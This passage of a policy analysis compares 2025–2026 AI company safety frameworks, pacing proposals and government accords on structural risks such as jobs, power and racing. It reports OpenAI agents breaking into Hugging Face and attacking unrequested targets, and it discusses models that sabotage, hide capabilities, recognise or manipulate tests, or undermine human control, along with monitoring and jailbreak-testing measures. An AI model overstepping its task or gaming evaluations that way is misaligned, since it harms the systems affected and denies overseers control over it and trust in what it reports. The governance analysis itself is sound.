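This may or may not work for a laboratory, but it doesn't work for structural risks, which the paper says often require new norms or institutions. Elections, court cases and treaty negotiations run on calendar time. Stopping might give institutions time to catch up, but Albanie was talking about stopping when developers can't show that continuing is safe, and nothing in DeepMind's plan measures whether society has kept up. Rivals might also carry on, which is the reason the paper gives for doubting what one company's restraint can achieve.

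*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that society would have less time to adapt, and that labour market disruption could come much sooner. It also gives some reasons for hope. AI systems may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they become superhuman in general, which would provide a warning, and AI could help people adapt faster. Albanie told Filan that he had been thinking about tools to help people who allocate resources make good decisions when they have less calendar time. Such tools could help officials understand their options faster, but would do less to settle disagreements about what people want.

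Both of DeepMind's claims could still be true, because a cause can build up slowly and end in sudden harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Shah and colleagues cite, quotes Paul Christiano's prediction of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" whose underlying patterns could eventually "cause sudden breakdowns". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example could unfold the same way, with years of improvements in tracking submarines followed by a crisis that lasts days. In both cases there is plenty of time to act before the crisis but very little once it begins.

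Under section 4.4, an unintended harm that happens too fast for anyone to counteract, like the imagined ten-minute market crash, isn't structural. If such a harm also transforms society as it happens, it isn't a mistake either, so rapid social upheaval has no clear place in the paper.

Shah and colleagues don't give slowness as a reason for excluding structural risks, so the exclusion doesn't depend on it. But timing affects how long the work can wait. If AI research accelerates, most of the time for building institutions, and their best chance of keeping up, will come before the acceleration. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI systems could plausibly exist by 2030. They argue that developers must prepare for misuse and misalignment before the evidence is clear, but they leave even the development of approaches to structural risks to future work.

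## Which risks the companies' safety frameworks cover

Google DeepMind's paper leaves some structural risks to future work, and the company would break no rule if it never addressed them. A safety framework is supposed to be stricter because it sets thresholds, and the developer must provide particular safeguards or reports once a model reaches one. A company's staff may still work on a risk that has no threshold, but if the company neglects that risk, nobody can show that it has broken its own rules.

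The most recent of the three frameworks is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework got its current categories in April 2025, but the company has been changing its rules since its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the planned rewrite on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

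The table gives OpenAI's categories as of April 2025 and DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for known and novel ones | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Misalignment | AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage | No threshold of its own; OpenAI studies related abilities, such as undermining safeguards | Reasoning and stealth that would let a model undermine human control |
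| Mistakes | None | None | None |
| Structural risk | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |
| More than one area | Automated research and development (R&D) | AI self-improvement | Faster or automated AI research |

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI does, and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, it put a model at its highest level, "Critical", for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's explanation for such gaps is that its policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. (It also keeps legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents.)

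The absence of mistakes is less surprising. The frameworks deal with severe harm, and DeepMind's authors had already argued that mistakes rarely cause it.

### The threshold closest to a structural risk

All three companies track how far AI can speed up research, and Anthropic does so partly because of structural risk. Its threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic worries that fast progress in these fields could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. It also expects faster AI research to bring every other danger on its list sooner. For now, it tests only whether AI can speed up AI research, which is easier to assess.

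A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. This is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the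 best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. (The staff figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may well be inflated.)

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic has seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed but AI keeps it at the old rate, AI has doubled the speed, yet Anthropic no longer counts this. The trend might simply continue, and Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The change also makes some sense for structural risk, since governments and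 labour markets have to cope with the actual speed of progress.

Anthropic soon had to apply the new wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

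On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the earlier judgement was about a single model, while the announcement was about the expected course of the company's research. Using forecasts lets Anthropic act before benchmark scores confirm that progress has already accelerated, but the company hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

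Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, its plan requires it to finish ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish the results. These measures guard against thieves, disloyal insiders and misaligned models, but none is aimed at the balance of power. Even if Anthropic carried out the whole plan, nobody stole or abused the model, and the model did exactly what Anthropic wanted, one country could still gain a decisive lead in weapons research.

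Anthropic's recommendations to the industry come a little closer to covering structural risk. They include controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using its AI to cause a catastrophe. These controls would limit what a few people at the top could do with a very powerful model, though Anthropic treats them as a defence against malicious insiders. So structural harm is part of the reason for the threshold, but the safeguards that follow from it are for misuse and misalignment.

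### What Anthropic will do alone

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends to the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plan regardless of what other companies do. It promises to promote the industry recommendations by example, research and lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments differ little from the industry standard. Anthropic promises to maintain its present protections, including classifiers that block dangerous answers, restricted access to less guarded versions of its models, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. It expects these protections to meet the industry standard, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

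The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends to the industry is larger for novel weapons. Its threshold is AI that can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and help the team build a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, extended to more kinds of use, and policy advice on early detection. It recommends that all developers protect their models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal a model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic thinks the danger calls for these measures, but doesn't promise to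 take them alone.

For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's own plan is mainly to report what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how large it thinks the risk is. The recommended standard is a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, since models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

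Anthropic also sets itself dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one that it met early. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme. It declared the goal completed on 6 October. Readers can check a goal like this, unlike most of the promises in the strategy documents. But this goal concerns misuse, and nobody has proposed a similar test for whether a company is making an AI race worse.

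Outsiders can follow the rest mainly through the risk reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research on their own. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it considers the risk significant in absolute terms, it must say so, even if its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

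Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a detailed chapter on misalignment. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment. Its review may be unreliable because the report concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted, but Anthropic can compare its comments with those of human reviewers.

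Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the reviewers.

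These reports also cover competition, a structural problem, but mostly as a reason for accepting more risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, it may still justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It then has to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

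### How racing changed the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

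Anthropic dropped this rule when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, mainly because of a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world may end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

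Anthropic also had practical reasons for the rewrite. It had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and it could no longer be very sure when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic records on its policy page that two weeks before the rewrite it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but it admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The timing looks convenient, since the old rule was about to become burdensome. But Anthropic had already decided to write sabotage reports for its more capable models without waiting to be sure that they had crossed the threshold.

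An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
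- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. It won't necessarily delay anything.

This list leaves out the most worrying kind of race. Suppose four rivals are close behind Anthropic, and three can show that their models are safe while the fourth keeps everything secret. Neither situation applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence about the fourth rival. One secretive competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, because a pause would achieve least in such a race, but it also means that the promised safeguards get weaker as racing gets worse. Anthropic warned about competitive pressure in 2023 and now takes it as given in its policy.

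In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it keeps the right to pause in other circumstances, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to the company's own judgement, so an employee or regulator can't hold it to a pause.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an allowance much like Anthropic's old footnote. It lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. In 2026, Anthropic moved competition from a footnote about exceptions to the main argument of its policy.

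In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI values the new reports and roadmaps, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It fears that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

GovAI's fear fits Anthropic's own account of its influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which the company's good practices spread, partly because job candidates tell rivals that those practices are why they chose Anthropic. If Anthropic has that much influence, it should also expect rivals to follow when it weakens a rule. Weakening a rule in response to racing could therefore make the race a little worse.

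In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, of ways in which Anthropic's conduct conflicts with its warnings. Calvin complains that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that it was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on models that it uses only internally. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision. Much of Amodei's reply describes voluntary choices, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over what Anthropic should be required to do.

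Later in the year, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident caused the training delay. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

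The waiting period Anthropic adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same post for companies acting together. He said that Anthropic might lengthen it over time, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

These steps are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument from February. A developer can evidently hold back for several weeks without losing all its influence, and Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the timing was favourable, because OpenAI was also holding back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and had paused some internal training. Delaying for a few weeks while a rival also slows down is much easier than the open-ended pause that the old rule could have required. Amodei still considers a full pause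 infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI has removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in each category and would release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so the model came closest to the limit on persuasion.

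OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. A month earlier, its page on safety and alignment had listed personalised propaganda as an example of misuse, and an AI influencing people to do things they otherwise wouldn't as an example of misalignment. OpenAI still recognised both dangers, but a model's ability to persuade people would no longer stop its release.

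The criteria OpenAI introduced at the same time suggest why. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda usually works slowly, through many messages, and a company that spots a campaign can close the accounts behind it. DeepMind uses the same reasoning when it recommends watching for ordinary harms and responding after they appear.

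OpenAI's replacement measures are limited because they depend on someone breaking a rule where the company can see it. OpenAI can't enforce its ban on campaigning against someone who has stolen the model. Investigators looking for coordinated accounts also won't find anything wrong if millions of people separately ask a chatbot about politics and gradually come to share its views, because there is no culprit and no single conversation is harmful. The Model Spec could help by making the chatbot more even-handed, but only for OpenAI's own products.

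OpenAI's criteria also make it hard for most structural risks to qualify, because these risks tend to build up slowly and are difficult to measure in a model before release. The rule about timing doesn't exclude them all, since some, such as a gradual loss of human control over the economy, could be impossible to remedy. But OpenAI would need a way to test a model for its contribution to such an outcome, and it has not proposed one.

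Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe harm. DeepMind based the threshold on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, so it evidently considers manipulation measurable enough to test for.

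DeepMind classes this threshold as misuse, which by its definition requires a person who intends harm. A government that uses a chatbot to persuade people not to vote would be a clear case. If the same model changed as many minds without anyone planning it, DeepMind would class the harm as structural. A test of the model's persuasive ability could still give warning of both kinds of harm, because it measures what the model can do regardless of who uses it.

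## What became of the problems handed to governments and society

None of the three safety frameworks has a threshold for structural risk alone, so dealing with structural risks depends mostly on people outside the companies. In 2026 the companies' leaders wrote far more than before about the disruption of work, the concentration of power and racing between developers, but governments took on much less.

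### What the public rules cover

The European Union has come closest to imposing a binding duty. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way of meeting them, as its lead drafters explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

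The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not backed by law. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He calls it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

| Public text | Legal force | Risks it names for every developer | Room for structural risk |
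|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, if the developer identifies them |
| White House accord | None | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways | None named |

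The Code requires every company to assess four risks, all of which count as misuse or misalignment in the developers' own terms. These risks closely match those that Google DeepMind's framework already covers. Early drafts of the Code also included infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that has identified a risk estimates its likelihood and severity, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. This process is demanding, but it only applies to risks on the company's list. Apart from the four mandatory risks, the company compiles that list itself from broad types of risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to harms to democratic processes.

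ALLAI also says companies must look for risks arising from the model. That wording suits a bioweapon recipe much better than a structural risk, which by the 2019 definition would stay about the same if any one model changed. A company could truthfully say that if its model didn't replace a group of office workers, a competitor's would. Every company could give the same answer, and then nobody would have to assess those job losses.

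According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord commits each company to four layers of control: it monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", so the government handed these questions back to the developers.

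(The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, imposes no duties on anyone.)

### Work

OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026. Its proposals include a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly, and faster construction of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* also lists shorter working weeks, a "right to AI", and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Under the proposals, data centres would have to cover their own energy costs and bring in local tax revenue.

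The paper goes well beyond OpenAI's 2025 safety page, which had no measures aimed at inequality. Most of the new measures, such as a national wealth fund, need a legislature, though any employer can introduce a shorter working week. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and invites others to choose among them through the democratic process.

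OpenAI's own commitments were fairly small. It would collect feedback, hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and start a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some critics considered the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, notes that it appeared while OpenAI faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. These are largely objections to OpenAI's motives, which are hard to judge from a policy paper. Whether OpenAI campaigns for a particular bill that would cost it money would be better evidence.

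Dario Amodei of Anthropic had covered the same subject in a January essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but the remedies depend on an argument about why AI differs from earlier machines.

Machines have usually replaced parts of jobs. If a machine does 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages may even rise. Once machines do nearly everything on the farm, people move to factories and later to offices. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat with AI, because it is improving faster than people can retrain. It also affects finance, consulting and law at the same time, so someone who loses an entry-level job in one can't easily move to another. When an AI system has a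 gap that a person could fill, developers train the next model to close it.

He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he agreed that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. He also concedes that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but he thinks this will only delay the job losses.

Some of Amodei's remedies are for companies. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models in each industry. Developers can steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of doing the same with fewer, although they will have to serve both kinds of customer to stay competitive. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These measures partly answer Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had suggested that developers could do little about structural risks. But Amodei thinks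 that a macroeconomic problem of this size will ultimately need government intervention, and he suggests progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular.

Neither the accord nor the EU's mandatory list covers employment. The nearest thing Washington has to a public body responsible for it is the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The report may well discuss jobs, but it won't oblige anyone to act.

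### Power

Amodei's January essay also sorts the dangers differently from Anthropic's "Core Views" of 2023. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

1. Autonomy risks: the newcomers may have hostile goals of their own.
2. Misuse for destruction: they may follow instructions, including those of terrorists.
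3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company may control them and use them to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: they may cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth radically, even if they are entirely peaceful.
5. Indirect effects: the rapid change they bring may destabilise society in ways that are hard to foresee.

The first of these is misalignment and the last two are mostly structural. Amodei's new step is to split misuse by who is likely to do it. Where attack is easier than defence, even weak people can cause great destruction, and the danger is that there are many of them. The danger of someone seizing power comes from actors who are already strong, because they would have to overcome everyone else. The two dangers also need different safeguards, since a filter that blocks a terrorist's questions about viruses does not restrain a government that owns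 the model. OpenAI had named the second danger in 2023 but reduced it to a few phrases in 2025.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the strong actors, followed by democracies with competitive AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him. A company could, for example, use its products to manipulate its many users. DeepMind's definitions don't fit this case well, because the developer itself wants the harm.

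He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for such companies. They might publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. He also wants legal limits on what democratic governments do with AI, especially mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

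Power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it. Amodei argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for people's work. If AI does that work, ordinary people lose their leverage, and a few very rich people may control policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or roughly $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote, before most of AI's economic effects. Amodei proposes largely the same taxes and philanthropy as he does for unemployment, along with a less political relationship between AI companies and the government.

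OpenAI proposes that governments set up a public wealth fund, which could spread some of the gains from AI more widely. But about five months before making this proposal, OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits, which had served a similar purpose.

The accord does little about this. Its stated purpose is to give people confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", but a model that helps its owner manipulate an election may be doing what the owner intends. The EU's wider list is better here because it includes harms to democratic processes. However, the company still has to identify such a harm itself, and if Amodei is right to include AI companies on his own list, the company may also be causing it.

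### Racing

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if all the companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. Within democracies, a common legal framework would address competition between companies.

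Eight months later, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets that nobody asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

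He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Using the models of that period to study misaligned agents was, in his comparison, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. (Scott Alexander's account of how busy alignment researchers were that year suggests otherwise.)

Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
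- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step is an example of a problem that developers can't solve by being more responsible. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement among AI companies to release better models more slowly could look like the kind it exists to prevent. Companies that wanted to stop racing might therefore need permission to make such an agreement.

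They did ask for it. Altman had written in 2023 that coordinated slowing would likely be important, and he responded favourably to the essay, as did Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

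According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of competition between states would predict both reactions. The accord that Trump signed later that month covers monitoring and audits but sets no limit on pace. The White House also agreed to an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it leaves both countries with the same reasons to race.

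In November, Amodei published what he called an early outline of possible legislation. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, and another is pacing in general. These are still a company executive's proposals, but if lawmakers adopted them, racing would be the first of the three problems with a binding US rule aimed directly at it.

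### Structural risk outside the safety plans

OpenAI published its ideas about work through its Global Affairs department, and Amodei published his on a personal website. Neither text changed either company's safety framework, so no level of unemployment would oblige them to act.

In Amodei's writing, safety has become separated from economic and political questions. Earlier in 2026, he included macroeconomics and the balance of power among five policy areas to rethink. The five principles in his November outline are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing. None is about jobs or the distribution of power. This is partly because he was writing about safety legislation, but narrowing the subject this way is also how problems get dropped from a plan. The outline covers racing because racing makes models more dangerous. The September essay names economic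 disruption as a serious risk, but its plan mainly responds by allowing more time for public debate.

Google DeepMind's later work on groups of agents is an exception, because its researchers treat a structural risk as something they can engineer against. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of differently skilled AI agents, none of which is an AGI alone. If this "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is right, testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

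A framework published in December 2025 would place AI agents in "sandbox economies", virtual markets where they deal with one another under rules that people design. These markets can be fully closed or partly open to the outside world. Agents build up reputations, auditors can trace what happened, and overseers watch for collective risks. DeepMind's April 2025 paper had deferred the question of dangerous requests between AI systems, and the framework at least gives researchers a setting in which to study it.

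The approach would also suit a case like the imagined ten-minute market crash, because whoever runs the market could slow or halt trading. It works less well for the three problems above, because nobody designs the labour market as a whole or sets the rules of the race between AI companies. Even among agents, the designer can't control another company's system unless the companies agree on common rules. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed a framework, but others still need to build and adopt it.

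### Who should decide

One defense of the handovers is that developers lack the legitimacy to decide these questions themselves. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and how much inequality a country accepts, or whom it taxes, is a political question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a version of this argument against Amodei. He agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, especially as Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If Karpf is right, a developer that keeps these questions for itself is worse than one that hands them over.

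But handing off these problems works only if somebody accepts them. The American government declined the developers' request for help with pacing and returned the task of setting safety standards to the developers. Neither the accord nor the EU's mandatory list creates a duty to address work or concentrated wealth. Until that changes, saying "society should decide" leaves the outcome to the companies and their customers.

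The companies also try to influence the decisions they hand to governments. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "advocated very hard" for controls on chip exports and for regulation. His safety reasons for export controls are serious, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his pacing proposals would also help established companies, because small rivals can't afford heavy regulation. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which makes it harder to treat Accenture's scrutiny as independent.

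The charge of building a cartel is less convincing when applied to existing laws. Amodei notes that two state laws on AI transparency, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He has also suggested taxes on his own industry, which seem unlikely to enrich Anthropic. A stricter limit on how fast all companies can develop AI could still protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect, so lawmakers would need advice from people who don't work for the leading companies.

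A developer can advise lawmakers and leave the decision to them, but it has less excuse for leaving everything to them when part of the problem is its own conduct. A company can limit what its chief executive may do with its computing power, or publish data on which jobs its customers are automating, without waiting for a government to act. Anthropic already publishes such data. Amodei wrote only that there "may also be value" in commitments like the limit on a chief executive.

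## The same scenarios sorted by each document

The table sorts six scenarios, including danger from a company's own leaders, by the definitions in each strategy document. The documents differ on whether a company should count its leaders among the possible dangers. A limit on what a chief executive may do with the company's computing power makes sense only if it does. Altman's 2023 post and Anthropic's essay name kinds of risk without defining them formally, so their columns involve more interpretation.

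| Scenario | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to attack infrastructure | Misuse | Misuse, which is not one of the two main sources of risk | Misuse | Misuse |
| A model gives answers it knows are false | Accident, if the harm is drastic | Technical alignment problem | Misaligned AI | Misalignment |
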